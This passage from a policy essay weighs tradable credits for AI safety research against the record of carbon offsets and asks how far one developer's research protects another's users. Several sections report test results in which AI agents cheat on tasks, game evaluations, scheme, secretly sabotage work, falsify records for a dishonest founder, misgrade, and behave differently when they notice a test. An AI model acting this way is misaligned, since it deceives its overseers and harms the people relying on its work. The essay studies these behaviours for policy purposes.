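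A regulator could avoid all of these questions about inputs by paying for safer models. Tests now show large differences between models. Gray Swan, a security company, launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026. It reports how often AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. The company keeps the test questions private so that developers can't train on them. In one scenario, an agent that had to free up space deleted a large file that another team was using (Faisal 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*).

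OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8 percent of runs and Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0 percent. InternetUA reports rates of 4.1 percent for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, 50.9 percent for Grok 4.7 and 62.8 percent for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash.

If each percentage point of improvement earned one credit, a developer that went from 62.8 to 8.0 percent would earn about 55. OpenAI could not earn even one, because its best model is already below 1 percent. The regulator could instead award a credit each time a developer halves its percentage. The first developer would then earn about three credits, and OpenAI would earn one by reaching 0.4 percent.

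Such small rates are hard to measure. In 1,000 independent runs, a model with a true rate of 0.8 percent will cheat four times or fewer about one time in ten. An unchanged model would then appear to have halved its rate. If a developer submitted ten versions with the same true rate, there would be about a 65 percent chance that at least one earned the credit by luck.

The wording of the task can matter more than the model. In *Reward-Hacking is potentially ill-defined*, Hoang (2026) asked OpenAI's Astra to play chess as a test of its own ability. Astra used a chess program in all 20 games. When Hoang added a definition of "your own ability", Astra used the program in none of five games. The first result may show dishonesty, or only a different reading of the instructions.

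The amount of cheating found also depends on how carefully people look for it. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) examined 1,518 attempts by 22 models at cybersecurity tasks, some with a warning against cheating and some without. Without a warning, 37.1 percent of successful attempts involved cheating. Earlier audits had found it in 0.3 percent of all logs and 3.4 percent of successes. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) notes that human and AI judges can both be unreliable, and plants loopholes in the tasks so that a program can record when a model uses one. This makes the count more reliable for the planted loopholes, but not for others.

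If a score earned money, developers would look for the cheapest way to improve it. In Kouremetis's experiment, adding a few sentences of strict warnings to the prompt cut the cheating rate from 33.0 to 8.5 percent, almost two halvings. But four models cheated more after a warning, and some cheating moved from searching the web to probing the test system. A developer could earn credits by adding such warnings to its product without doing any research.

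Training could have the same effect and be harder to notice. Cotra (2026) points out in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that it's already hard to tell whether companies' training has simply taught models to game alignment tests. Keeping test questions private helps, but a developer that knows what kinds of scenarios a test contains can write similar ones and train on them.

A good score may also not predict behavior in normal use. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports experiments in which agents that rarely cheated alone cheated 94 percent of the time after seeing a teammate's cheat accepted. A developer could earn credits for agents that behave well alone, then sell those agents to customers who use them in teams.

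### Which unit for a floor, a payment or a market?

To enforce a floor, a regulator only has to decide whether a developer has done enough. Published chip-hours, with an auditor to check the logs, are good enough for that if the floor is well above the measurement error. With a floor of 25 percent, a six-percentage-point error would be serious but would leave most of the obligation intact. Developers should also report staff time, because a sudden rise in safety compute with no change in the people or AI agents doing the work would suggest that the compute figures were padded.

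An alternative compliance payment can use the same unit. The regulator needs to know how many chip-hours are missing and what to charge for each, which it can base on chip rents. It doesn't need to know what the missing research would have found. A false log would still cost the fund money. Under a 25 percent requirement, a developer that reported 24 percent but actually spent 18 would pay for one missing percentage point instead of seven.

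A market requires much more, because an hour of A's research has to be worth about as much as the hour it replaces at C. Chip-hours, staff-years and paper counts can't establish that. Test scores come closest to measuring what the public wants, but they would probably become less reliable once developers could sell the improvements. So none of the five units is ready for open trading. Scores would be more useful to the shared fund, because a good result there wouldn't cancel any developer's obligation. The fund could run its own tests to decide which research to keep supporting.

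## Would the credited research have been done anyway?

Even with a perfect unit of measurement, an auditor could confirm that developer A did 150 units of safety research but not determine how many A would have done if nobody had bought its credits. Suppose A does 150 units a year because the research helps its own products, while B and C do only the 100 each that their floors require. Without trading, the three developers do 350 units. If A can sell the 50 units above its floor, B and C can buy 25 each and do 75 themselves. A still does 150, so the total falls to 300.

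This can happen without fraud. A did all the research it reported, the auditor counted it correctly, and B and C met their obligations with valid credits. But A's extra 50 units used to add to the research B and C did, and now they replace part of it. A also gets paid for research it was already doing.

The total falls by just as much if A responds to the credit price by doing more. With the earlier cost curves, A would do 150 units on its own if each one brought it $1.5 million in benefits. Once trading starts, credits would sell for about $0.86 million and A would expand to 236 units. But B would cut back to 43 and C to 21, so the three would again do 300. Trading reduces the total to the sum of the floors. If b is what a developer would do without trading and f is its floor, the loss is

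the sum, over all developers, of max(b − f, 0)

Sellers with no floor can cause a larger loss. Suppose university groups already do 60 units a year with philanthropists' money. If they could sell those units as credits, the developers would have to do only 240 of their 300, even though the universities had done no additional research. Carbon offsets have the same structure, because the sellers aren't subject to the emissions limit that the buyers have to meet.

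### How a carbon offset is counted

A carbon offset is a credit for one tonne of greenhouse gas that a project has avoided or removed. To decide how many credits a project earns, somebody has to estimate its baseline, meaning what it would have emitted without the money from credits:

credits = baseline emissions − actual emissions

Suppose a forest owner claims that logging would have released 100,000 tonnes, and the forest instead releases 60,000. The owner sells 40,000 credits, and the buyers emit 40,000 tonnes more than their limit would otherwise allow. If the forest would have released only 65,000 tonnes without the project, the project avoided 5,000 tonnes and the trade raised emissions by 35,000.

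Because owners choose whether to take part, those whose baselines are too high are more likely to enroll, so errors in the baselines don't average out. Economists call this adverse selection. Suppose two owners each have an official baseline of 100,000 tonnes. The first would have logged enough to release that much, and must give up $2 million of timber to avoid 40,000 tonnes, or $50 per credit. The second never planned to release more than 60,000 tonnes and gives up nothing by enrolling. At a credit price of $10, only the second owner enrolls, and none of the 40,000 credits represents a reduction.

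### What researchers found

The largest offset program, the United Nations' Clean Development Mechanism, tried to screen out projects that would have been built anyway. It approved a wind farm only if the expected return was too low without credits and high enough with them. But the companies supplied the figures, and officials could rarely verify them.

In *Do Carbon Offsets Offset Carbon?*, Calel, Colmer and colleagues (2025) checked the results for India using data on 1,346 wind farms, 476 of which had registered for credits. They looked for registered farms that were larger, windier and closer to the electricity grid than a farm built without credits in the same state and year. For example, one company received credits for a 91.8-megawatt farm in Gujarat, while another built a 7.5-megawatt farm ten miles away without credits, despite less wind and a longer grid connection. The larger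 farm was almost certainly worth building without credits, since the smaller one was worth building on a worse site.

By this test, 257 of the registered farms would very likely have gone ahead anyway, and they received 52 percent of the credits. A lottery would have given fewer credits to such farms. The method counts only the obvious cases, so the true share could be higher. An unsubsidized farm may have had a hidden advantage, such as cheap land, but Calel and colleagues show that such a factor would have to match the program's decisions almost perfectly to overturn the result.

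The results were even worse at factories in China. *Paying to pollute* (VoxDev, 2025), by the economists Chen, Ryan and Xu, reports that manufacturers that registered projects had predicted a 20 percent fall in emissions. Their emissions instead rose by 49 percent over four years, compared with 25 percent at firms whose applications failed. The article attributes 70 percent of the increase to selection, because fast-growing firms were more likely to take part, and the rest to firms using their more efficient equipment to expand production.

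California tried to avoid disputes about individual projects by using a common standard, under which a forest earns credits at the start for the carbon it holds above a regional average. In *Systematic over-crediting in California's forest carbon offsets program*, Badgley, Freeman and colleagues (2022) found that these averages mix very different kinds of forest, so an owner can earn credits because the local species naturally hold more carbon. They recalculated the averages for 65 projects using only similar forests and found that 30 million of the projects' 102 million credits were unjustified, an excess worth about $410 million. That estimate covers only the error in the averages, not any error in what owners said they would do without credits. Nearly all of them claimed they would log about as heavily as the rules let them assume. The Environmental Defense Fund's *New Research Shows Opportunity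 to Improve California Forest Carbon Market* also reports too many credits in one region of the state.

*Action needed to make carbon offsets from tropical forest conservation work* (West, Wunder and colleagues, 2023) compared deforestation at 26 project sites in six countries, after each project began, with deforestation in unprotected areas. For each site, the researchers combined unprotected areas to match the site's past deforestation. Six sites showed some evidence of less deforestation than their comparison areas. The projects with enough data were expected to generate 89 million credits by 2020, but only 5.5 million, or about 6 percent, probably represented real reductions. West and colleagues suggest that project developers may have relied on alarming past trends, kept the same baseline for ten years while conditions changed, or deliberately inflated the baseline to sell more credits.

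Probst, Toetzke and colleagues (2024), in *Systematic assessment of the achieved emission reductions of carbon crediting projects*, combined 14 studies of 2,346 projects. The types of project covered account for about a fifth of all credits issued. They estimate that less than 16 percent of the credits represented real reductions. The share was 11 percent for efficient cookstoves and 25 percent for avoided deforestation, while Chinese wind farms and American forest management projects showed no significant reduction. The share was highest, at 68 percent, for destroying HFC-23, a powerful greenhouse gas that refrigerant factories produce as waste. But some factories made extra waste gas to be paid for destroying it. An AI developer that earned credits for improving its test scores could similarly start with a needlessly unsafe model.

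Outside auditors approved these projects. *Are Carbon Offsets Fixable?* (Romm, Lezak and Alshamsi, 2025) explains that the seller usually chooses and pays the auditor, while the registries that issue credits compete for business and earn a fee on each one. In a sample from another United Nations program, 77 percent of the projects approved by the largest auditor had implausible claims that they needed the credits, compared with 12 percent for the other auditors. The largest auditor was still gaining market share. A regulator of safety research should therefore assign auditors to developers instead of letting each seller hire its own.

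### The replies, and what later studies made of them

Verra, the registry whose rules the forest projects followed, rejected the findings on tropical forests. Its *Response to New West et al. Study in Science Magazine* (2023) objects that the researchers drew conclusions from 24 of Verra's 93 registered projects. Mitchard, Carstairs and colleagues (2023), one of whom sat on a Verra advisory group, criticize the study in more detail in *Serious errors impair an assessment of forest carbon projects*. They point out that three of the four comparison areas for a rainforest project in the Democratic Republic of the Congo were savanna. They also found that removing one step of the study's method reversed the result at seven sites, and that the satellite data miss some deforestation.

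These objections are serious, but correcting the arithmetic changed little. West and colleagues had divided by the number of credits projects expected, rather than the smaller number they received. After fixing that and a second calculation error, Mitchard and colleagues raised the estimated share of real credits from 6.1 to 9.8 percent. They argue that better data and comparison areas would raise it further.

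Two studies published in 2026 tested that argument. *Learning lessons from over-crediting to ensure additionality in forest carbon credits* (Swinfield, Williams and colleagues, 2026) combined six evaluations of 44 projects and found that, overall, projects claimed 10.7 times as much avoided deforestation as the evaluations supported. The satellite data it tested showed more deforestation inside the projects than the projects' own maps did, so deforestation missed by the satellite data can't explain the gap. The areas that projects had chosen as comparisons were easier to reach than the projects themselves and had less forest cover at the start. One project in Peru was on average 25.5 hours' travel from the nearest town or city, but its comparison area was only 13.8 hours away. Some of the study's authors had also written the earlier evaluations, so it isn't fully independent of them.

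*Unobserved confounders cannot explain over-crediting in avoided deforestation carbon projects* (Guizar-Coutiño, Nicholson and colleagues, 2026) tests whether findings of over-crediting arose because researchers had overlooked local threats to the forests. For 23 projects, the claims were 3.9 times the paper's own estimates. Even if the analysis had missed a factor three times as strong as travel time, the strongest influence it could measure, six of the 23 projects would still have claimed too much. Five projects had claimed less than they achieved.

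The estimates differ widely, but in all of them credits far exceed real reductions. Eos' *REDD+ Results and Realities* describes another study, from 2025, in which only 13.2 percent of reported credits could be matched to forest that projects had saved.

Defenders have a stronger argument about the projects themselves, since 36 of the 44 that Swinfield and colleagues examined had reduced deforestation. The University of Cambridge's *Carbon credits have enabled vital protection of tropical forests* quotes Julia Jones, who worked on both 2026 studies, as saying that bad credits don't necessarily mean bad projects. Similarly, developer A's 150 units may be excellent research, but that doesn't justify letting B and C do 50 fewer.

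Verra replaced its main method for these projects in late 2023. The carbon market's integrity council approved the new method, though four members publicly explained their objections, some of which Verra calls flawed and inaccurate. According to Calyx Global's *VM0048 after two years* (2026), the first credits under the new method were about to appear in April 2026. Swinfield and colleagues support having independent parties assess the projects and giving developers fewer methods to choose from, but also want registries to issue credits only after comparing each project with similar unprotected forest.

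That kind of check would hardly be possible for AI. For comparison, the forest researchers could search whole countries for similar areas, and Calel and colleagues had hundreds of unsubsidized wind farms. A safety floor might cover five developers, each unusual and all subject to the same law. If the regulator misjudged what A would have done anyway, nobody could show it afterward with much confidence.

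### Three other ways a credit can fail

A forest credit can also fail even when the forest was in danger and the owner protected it. Safety research has a version of each problem.

| Problem | In a forest | In safety research |
|---|---|---|
| Additionality | The owner never planned to log | The developer needed the research anyway |
| Leakage | Loggers move to another forest | The developer takes staff from safety work that earns no credits |
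| Permanence | The trees burn down later | The results stop applying to newer models |
| Double counting | Two buyers claim the same tonne | Two governments accept the same unit |

Leakage is probably the most serious of the last three. Romm and colleagues cite research estimating that leakage typically exceeds 70 percent when a project stops commercial logging in one place, but California deducts only 20 percent. If A earned 20 credits by moving researchers away from uncredited safety work worth 15 units, only five units would be new. An auditor who looked only at the credited projects would miss this, so developers would have to report all their safety work.

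Permanence matters less for research credits than for carbon offsets. Carbon dioxide can stay in the air for centuries, so a forest that burns after 20 years is a poor offset for it. A safety floor applies again every year, so a developer whose old results no longer help still has to do or buy new research.

A registry can prevent most double counting by numbering each credit and cancelling it after use, as Rhode Island does for renewable power. It would also have to check for other subsidies. If a unit cost A $1 million, A could receive $250,000 from the proposed 25 percent tax credit and $860,000 from the buyer. A would then receive more than it spent, even if the research was of no use to its products.

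### Safety work that developers already need

Developers do some safety work, such as training on human feedback and work against reward hacking, because customers won't pay for a product without it. They also have a commercial reason to protect a model from theft, since it is the company's most valuable asset. Haykel writes in *AI Security Tax Incentives* that the proposed tax credit covers eight areas, including security and data privacy. A company selling to banks or hospitals could hardly neglect those two.

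The EU's AI Act already requires developers of the most powerful models to test them and reduce large-scale risks. A credit for those tests would let a buyer skip research in exchange for work the seller had to do anyway. The same would be true of credits for the internal controls companies have promised under the White House accord, if they keep that promise.

The remaining work costs the developer money and mainly helps other people. It includes the exploratory research that Trout expects to be in short supply and tools that a developer publishes for competitors to use. But the regulator would have trouble distinguishing this work from projects the developer would fund anyway. Suppose two projects each cost $10 million, and one is worth $6 million to the developer and the other $12 million. Only the first needs a subsidy. The developer may know which is which, but the regulator sees two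 safety projects with the same budget. The developer would offer credits from the second project at almost any price, so those credits would fill the market first, much as apprenticeships for existing staff absorbed money from the British levy.

Whether research would have been done anyway also changes over time. A credit for training on human feedback might have paid for research that no product yet needed in 2017, when the method was new, but five years later it would have paid for product development. Renewable energy projects similarly became more likely to be built without credits as their costs fell. In 2019 Verra and Gold Standard, the two largest carbon credit registries, stopped accepting most new grid-connected renewable projects in richer countries, but they kept issuing credits to projects they had already approved. A regulator of safety credits should be able to stop crediting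 a type of research at short notice, including for developers that are already selling credits from it.

### Which baseline to use

The regulator could instead set a baseline for each developer's total research and issue credits only for units above it. The results below assume that A keeps doing 150 units and that B and C buy every credit A can sell.

| What A may sell | A's credits | Total research |
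|---|---|---|
| Everything above its floor of 100 (no separate baseline) | 50 | 300 |
| Everything above the industry average of 117 | 33 | 317 |
| Everything above its own 150 units last year | 0 | 350 |
| Everything above 117, with all three floors raised to 117 | 33 | 350 |

An industry average has the weakness that Badgley and colleagues found in California. A is above average for its own reasons, so it earns 33 credits without doing anything new. Developers below the average don't lose credits to offset these.

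A baseline of past research prevents that, but it puts developers that started early at a disadvantage. If C raises its research from 100 to 150 units, it earns 50 credits, while A, which already does 150, earns none. A developer that expects such a rule also has a reason to delay research until the baseline is set. If A cut its research from 150 to 100 units in the baseline year and then went back to 150, it could sell 50 credits a year. The public would lose 50 units of research before the scheme began and another 50 every year afterward.

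The tax credit designed by Americans for Responsible Innovation seems to subsidize existing research as well as new research, despite a "maintenance of effort" rule that requires a developer to spend more than it did the year before. Haykel writes that the rule prevents this, but in the worked example, an imaginary developer called Matrix spends $40 million and receives a 25 percent credit on all of it, or $10 million. If Matrix had spent $39 million the year before, the government would grant a $10 million credit for $1 million of new research. Haykel also describes the $10 million as income exempt from tax, which at a 21 percent rate would save Matrix only $2.1 million, still about twice the cost of the new research.

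Matrix could earn even more credit by changing only the timing of its spending. It would never earn a credit if it spent $40 million every year, but alternating between $20 million and $60 million would earn it a $15 million credit every second year for the same total spending.

Paying 25 percent of only the increase would remove most of this waste. Matrix would get $250,000 for its extra $1 million. But it would have little reason to commit to a lasting increase. If it permanently raised its spending by $10 million a year, it would earn $2.5 million in the first year and nothing after that, because the higher spending would become its new baseline.

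Growth is also a problem for any baseline measured in dollars or chips. In Gan's scenario, a developer's compute quadruples in a year. At that rate, a developer with one million chips could grow to four million and cut the share it uses for safety research from 8 percent to 4 percent. Its safety research would still double, from 80,000 chips to 160,000, so it would qualify for the credit while giving safety half as much priority. Growth caused the reverse problem at the Chinese factories, where it outweighed any saving from better equipment. A past-spending rule for AI should therefore compare shares of compute rather than amounts.

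For a market among developers that all have floors, the option in the last row of the table seems best. Raising every floor to 117 units and allowing trade produces as much research as floors of 100 without trade. A still gains from having started early. The regulator needs a reasonable estimate of the total, but doesn't have to guess what each developer would have done. It would also have to revise the floors as developers found more commercial uses for safety research. If A's own research grew to 200 units, the floors would have to be about 133 to produce as much research as floors of 100 without trade.

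This approach can't protect against credits from outside sellers, because those sellers have no floor to raise. It also concentrates the work. With the earlier cost curves and floors of 117, A would expand to 264 units, three quarters of the total, while B would do 57 and C 29. People who use B's and C's models would benefit from A's research only if its results also apply to those models.

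## Does research on one developer's models make another's safer?

A tonne of carbon dioxide does the same harm wherever a factory emits it, because the gas mixes throughout the atmosphere. A German company can therefore buy permits from a Polish one without leaving anyone in Germany worse off. Safety credits would work as well only if research at developer A protected developer C's users as much as C's own research would.

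Transfer, written t, measures how far that is true. It runs from 0, when research helps only the developer that does it, to 1, when it helps every developer equally. A developer's protection is then

own research + t × everyone else's research

In the trading example, A, B and C each do 100 units without trade, and 171, 86 and 43 units with it. If t is 0.5, each developer's protection without trade is 100 + 0.5 × 200, or 200. Trade lowers C's protection to 171 and raises A's to 236.

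| Transfer (t) | Each developer without trade | A with trade | B with trade | C with trade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 171 | 86 | 43 |
| 0.25 | 150 | 204 | 139 | 107 |
| 0.5 | 200 | 236 | 193 | 171 |
| 0.75 | 250 | 268 | 246 | 236 |
| 1 | 300 | 300 | 300 | 300 |

If t is 1, trade harms nobody. If t is lower, C loses 1 − t units of protection for each unit of research it buys instead of doing itself. The three developers' combined protection stays the same, so trade in effect moves protection from C's users to A's. That is a bad exchange if C has the most users, which it might, since demand for its chips from so many customers may be the reason its costs are high.

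Lawmakers could make up for C's loss by raising the floors. With floors of 117 units and trade, the three developers again spend $350 million and do 200, 100 and 50 units. C's protection is then 50 + 300t, compared with 100 + 200t under the original floors without trade. The two are equal when t is 0.5. When t is higher, all three developers' users are better protected for the same total cost, but when it is lower, C's users are still worse off.

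### Knowledge, application and safeguards

Nobody seems to have measured t directly, and it probably differs a lot between three kinds of work. Discoveries, such as that models misbehave in a certain situation, spread to every developer that reads about them. Applying a discovery means changing a particular model and testing the result, which each developer has to do again. Safeguards that run while people use a model, such as a filter that blocks dangerous requests, protect only the system they are attached to.

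Research on scheming, in which a model deceives people to pursue its own aims, shows that a developer can learn from another's safety research without its own models becoming safer. OpenAI worked with the testing organization Apollo Research to build situations in which a model could withhold or distort information that mattered to its task. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 all did so. OpenAI then trained versions of o3 and o4-mini to reason about rules against deception, and o3's rate of this behavior fell from 13 to 0.4 percent. Google and Anthropic could read about the method, but their models would not benefit until they did similar training themselves.

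Suppose 40 percent of A's research produces knowledge with a transfer of 0.8, 40 percent is application with a transfer of 0.1, and 20 percent goes to safeguards that don't transfer. The average transfer is then 0.36, and trade would cut C's protection from 172 to 135. If all of the research produced knowledge, trade would cut it only from 260 to 249. The type of work that earns credits therefore matters more to C's users than how many credits C buys.

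### Tests carry over better than fixes

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their own internal safety tests on the other's public models. OpenAI (2025) compared Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 with four of its own models, testing each model for scheming in 13 situations, 100 times per situation. OpenAI had designed almost all of these situations to make its own smaller models misbehave, yet the two companies' models schemed at almost the same average rate. A test that one developer builds can therefore find problems in another's models.

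The models' weaknesses were less alike. In one test, users tried to talk a math tutor into giving away full solutions. Sonnet 4 resisted appeals to authority, such as mentions of a program director, but was more likely to accept claims that the rules had changed during the conversation. OpenAI's o3 had the opposite weakness, so a fix copied from o3 would not have addressed Sonnet 4's problem. On factual questions, the Claude models refused to answer as much as 70 percent of the time, while o3 and o4-mini answered more often and hallucinated more.

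Models from the same company can also differ in safety. Techzine's *Anthropic and OpenAI publish joint alignment tests* (2025) reports that when Anthropic tested OpenAI's models, o3 behaved most robustly, while GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini were more willing to help with misuse such as making drugs. So what made one OpenAI model safer had not fully carried over to the others.

A year later, *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) made a larger comparison, putting models from six developers through the same simulated jobs. In one, a model could secretly sabotage an experiment it objected to. In another, the founder of a failing startup asked it to alter company records that showed a suspicious payment to him. In a third, the model had to grade whether another AI had followed instructions, and was told that an honest grade would train future models not to refuse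 unethical orders.

| Model | Secretly sabotaged the experiment | Altered the records | Gave the wrong grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 55% | 30% | 1% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | 65% | 11% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0% | 5% | 74% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 5% | 85% | 14% |
| DeepSeek V4 | 0% | 100% | 12% |

The sabotage and records figures come from only 20 runs per model, and the grading figures from 90. Lynch and colleagues also adjusted their scenarios while testing particular models, so a model's low rate may only mean that they didn't find the version that would make it misbehave. All the grading examples showed a Claude model refusing on ethical grounds, and other Claude models may be especially inclined to defend such refusals. Still, the differences are large enough to suggest that each developer has to look for problems in its own models.

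A fix for the grading problem worked differently even among Anthropic's models. Stricter instructions cut Claude Mythos Preview's wrong grades from 86 to 7 percent, but the model then gave no valid grade in 76 percent of cases, mostly because it refused. Claude Opus 4.8 gave the correct grade 92 percent of the time under the same instructions. A developer that borrowed the fix would have to test whether its own model graded correctly or stopped giving valid grades.

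Testing tools are easier to share. Anthropic's Petri uses one AI model to play the users and invent the situations, and another to grade how the tested model behaves. *Petri 2.0* (2026) ran 181 scenarios twice on each model and found that xAI's Grok 4 stood out for taking actions nobody had asked for and then lying about them. Anthropic has used Petri on every Claude model since Sonnet 4.5, and the UK AI Security Institute uses it to test whether models would sabotage AI research. Anthropic has since handed Petri's development to a nonprofit, Meridian Labs, so that other companies will trust the results.

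Petri also needs some adjustment for each model. Many models notice that they are being tested and may behave better as a result. Anthropic's changes to make the scenarios more realistic cut this awareness by a median of 47 percent in Claude models, but by less in many others. A newer add-on makes tests more realistic by using the instructions and software that surround the model in real use, which an outside tester may not have.

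### Findings about the inside of a model

An interpretability finding in one model may not hold in another, even though most large models share the same basic design. Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, argues that the field has no clear principles for when such findings transfer. Trott looked for one of the simplest components, which directs a model's attention to the word or word fragment just before the current one. The component appeared at about the same stage of training in four sizes of a small research model called Pythia, each trained nine times from different random starting points. Its position in the model varied much more, especially between sizes. A developer could therefore expect to find the component in its own model but would have to search for it.

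More complex findings are less dependable. *What, Where, and How* (2026) notes that a popular tool for breaking a model's activity into meaningful features produces a separate list for each model, with no built-in way to match the lists. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) searched for circuits, the groups of components that carry out a task, in 32 variants of four simple tasks. A circuit found with one variant often failed to explain how the same model handled another. A rival can hardly rely on such a circuit for a different model. A review, *Mechanistic Interpretability for Large Language Model Alignment* (2026), concludes that some circuits are universal but many are specific to a model or task.

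Researchers have had more success moving interventions between related models. *Shared Global and Local Geometry of Language Model Embeddings* (2025) steered the behavior of a larger Llama 3 model using adjustments that steer two small ones. In *PRISM*, Bonás, Almeida and colleagues (2026) found a pattern in a small model's internal activity that was linked to harmful actions, such as rejecting job candidates for attending public school. They used harmless requests to learn how the small model's activity corresponded to that of a larger model in the same family. Suppressing the corresponding pattern in the larger model reduced harmful actions in two of the three families tested.

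This method requires access to the internals of both models, which OpenAI and Anthropic don't give each other. The researchers also had to choose where and how strongly to intervene in each larger model. Strengthening the pattern can also do harm. When Bonás and colleagues did this, a model that had refused to filter candidates by school and neighborhood proposed doing so. Publishing such a result could help people remove the safety training from a model they can download.

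On this evidence, t is probably above one half for published tests and general findings, and well below it for fixes and detailed findings about one model's internals. Trade would then be reasonable for some safety research but would harm C's users for most of the rest.

### Secrecy and slow adoption

Even useful knowledge protects C only if A publishes it and C applies it in time. Suppose A publishes 80 percent of what it learns, 70 percent of that works on C's models, and C applies half of that in time. Transfer is then 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.5, or 0.28.

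Developers have good reasons to keep some safety research secret. Blomquist and colleagues write that testing procedures and incident plans are easy to separate from capability, but that alignment research and ways to supervise advanced AI are often closely tied to it. A developer that publishes alignment or supervision research may therefore help its rivals build stronger models. Governments may also hold back safety tools that they think give their country an advantage. Blomquist and colleagues suggest sharing sensitive results through trusted intermediaries, which would let C use A's method without making it public.

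Cooperation between rivals is also fragile. Shortly after the 2025 tests, Anthropic revoked OpenAI's access to its models, saying OpenAI had broken its terms of service. OpenAI's Wojciech Zaremba said the revocation was unrelated to the tests. A credit scheme that relied on such cooperation would need a legal duty to share.

Publishing safety research doesn't guarantee that developers will act on it. Understanding AI's *Labs are struggling to keep frontier models under control* reports that researchers had spent more than a year publishing warnings about the kind of misbehavior behind the real attacks of 2026. Critics had dismissed their experiments as too contrived. The blogger didiergirard (2026), in *Agents*, counts five incidents in three weeks that summer and argues that fixes for all of them had already been published. In one, Moonshot's Kimi K3 detected that it could reach the internet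 during a security test, downloaded the official solution and never attempted the task. Five incidents chosen by one commentator are weak evidence about the whole industry, but preventing the Kimi K3 incident would hardly have required new research.

Delay matters more when development is fast. In Gan's scenario the dangerous period lasts 18 months, so if C takes nine months to apply A's results, it benefits from them for only half that time. C may take longer than others, since it does only 43 units of its own and may have few people who can apply somebody else's work.

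The American nuclear industry found a way to speed up the adoption of safety practices. After the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, plant owners realized that one careless operator could ruin the reputation of all of them. Trout describes the institute they created, which inspects plants, collects the best practices and presses operators to adopt them. The industry's own insurer requires membership and uses the inspections to set premiums. AI developers have no equivalent, though in October 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) set out the technical practices it thinks they need most urgently. If developers had to adopt each other's proven methods, those that bought credits instead of doing their own research would lose less protection.

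### When the best or the weakest developer decides the risk

The protection formula adds up everyone's research, but some risks depend on a single developer. The economist Jack Hirshleifer drew this distinction for public goods in 1983. He imagined an island where each landowner builds part of the sea wall. Water comes in at the lowest part, so the weakest contributor determines everyone's safety. He contrasted this with a city defended by several missile batteries against one incoming missile, which is safe if the best shot hits.

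In the example, trading raises the largest research effort from 100 to 171 units and lowers the smallest from 100 to 43. Concentrating the work at A is an advantage if one developer's breakthrough would protect everyone, but it is dangerous if the least careful developer can cause a disaster for everyone.

Blomquist and colleagues put fundamental advances, such as methods for proving that a system is safe, in the best-shot group if others can use the results. They apply the weakest-link idea to basic safety measures and monitoring, which they want wherever companies develop or use AI. Misuse fits the weakest-link case especially well, because a criminal can choose whichever model helps most. In the test by Lynch and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 4.6 never altered the records for a dishonest founder, but the founder could have switched to DeepSeek V4, which always did.

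The risk that a developer loses control of its own model is somewhere in between. Suppose the chance of a disaster at each developer is 16 percent with no protection and halves with every 50 units. If t is 0.5, trade raises the chance of at least one disaster only from 3.0 to 3.2 percent, because A's extra safety makes up for most of C's loss. If t is 0, trade raises it from 11.5 to 14.6 percent. But if a developer needs at least, say, 60 units of its own work to keep control at all, C falls short, and no amount of work by A can make up for that.

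### Pollution that stays in the neighborhood

Southern California has tried tradable credits for pollutants that do more harm in some places than in others. Its Regional Clean Air Incentives Market, or RECLAIM, began in 1994 and let factories, refineries and power plants in the Los Angeles area trade credits for nitrogen oxides and sulfur oxides. Nitrogen oxides form smog, and the wind usually carries them inland from the coast, so the rules let inland plants buy credits from coastal plants but generally not the reverse.

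Some people feared that plants in poor neighborhoods would buy credits and keep polluting. The best-known example comes from a separate program, run by the same agency, that let oil companies scrap old cars instead of capturing the fumes from loading tankers. In 1999 the lawyer Richard Drury and colleagues argued that the program had spread the benefit over the whole region while leaving toxic fumes, including benzene, around a few terminals with mostly Latino neighbors.

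The evidence on RECLAIM is more favorable. In 2012 the economists Meredith Fowlie, Stephen Holland and Erin Mansur compared its plants with similar ones elsewhere in California that followed ordinary rules. Emissions fell about 20 percent more on average at the plants that could trade, and the change did not differ significantly with the income or ethnicity of the neighborhood, though a few places could still have got worse. Critics complained that cheap credits let refineries put off installing modern equipment, and in 2017 the agency decided to phase out the market and return to rules for each plant.

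Experience with the RECLAIM emissions market suggests that trading doesn't have to concentrate harm where people fear it will. This is less reassuring for AI, because RECLAIM covered hundreds of plants, and many neighborhoods were exposed to pollution from several of them. In a market of five developers, one large developer buying credits could leave hundreds of millions of users less protected.

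### Making a distant unit count for less

If research on one developer's models only partly applies to another's, a regulator can set a trading ratio that requires buyers to hold more than one credit for each unit of required research they don't do. American programs that let sewage plants pay farmers to reduce water pollution often require farmers to cut about two units of pollution for each unit the plant doesn't cut, partly because the farmers' reductions are less certain.

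For safety research, the natural trading ratio is 1/t. If t is 0.5, C must buy two credits for each unit of research it doesn't do. C gives up one unit of its own research and gets half the benefit of two units done at A, so its protection stays the same.

| | No trade | One credit per missing unit | Two credits per missing unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Units done by A, B and C | 100, 100, 100 | 171, 86, 43 | 150, 100, 75 |
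| Total research | 300 | 300 | 325 |
| Total cost | $350m | $257m | $325m |
| C's protection if t is 0.5 | 200 | 171 | 200 |

Two-for-one trading leaves no developer with less protection or a higher bill than it would have without trade. But it saves only $25 million instead of $93 million, before subtracting the cost of auditing credits. The right ratio for a transfer of 0.25 is four credits per missing unit, and at that ratio trade stops because C's last unit costs exactly four times as much as A's.

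The regulator would also have to guess t. If it required two credits per missing unit but t was 0.25, C's protection would fall from 150 to about 138. A separate ratio for each kind of research would be more accurate, but developers would argue over which category their work belonged in. A simpler option would be to give credits only for published tests, tools and general findings that another developer has managed to use. Even for those, the regulator would require two credits per missing unit until there is better evidence. Work on a developer's own models and safeguards would earn no credits.

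## Does the option to pay weaken a company's own commitment?

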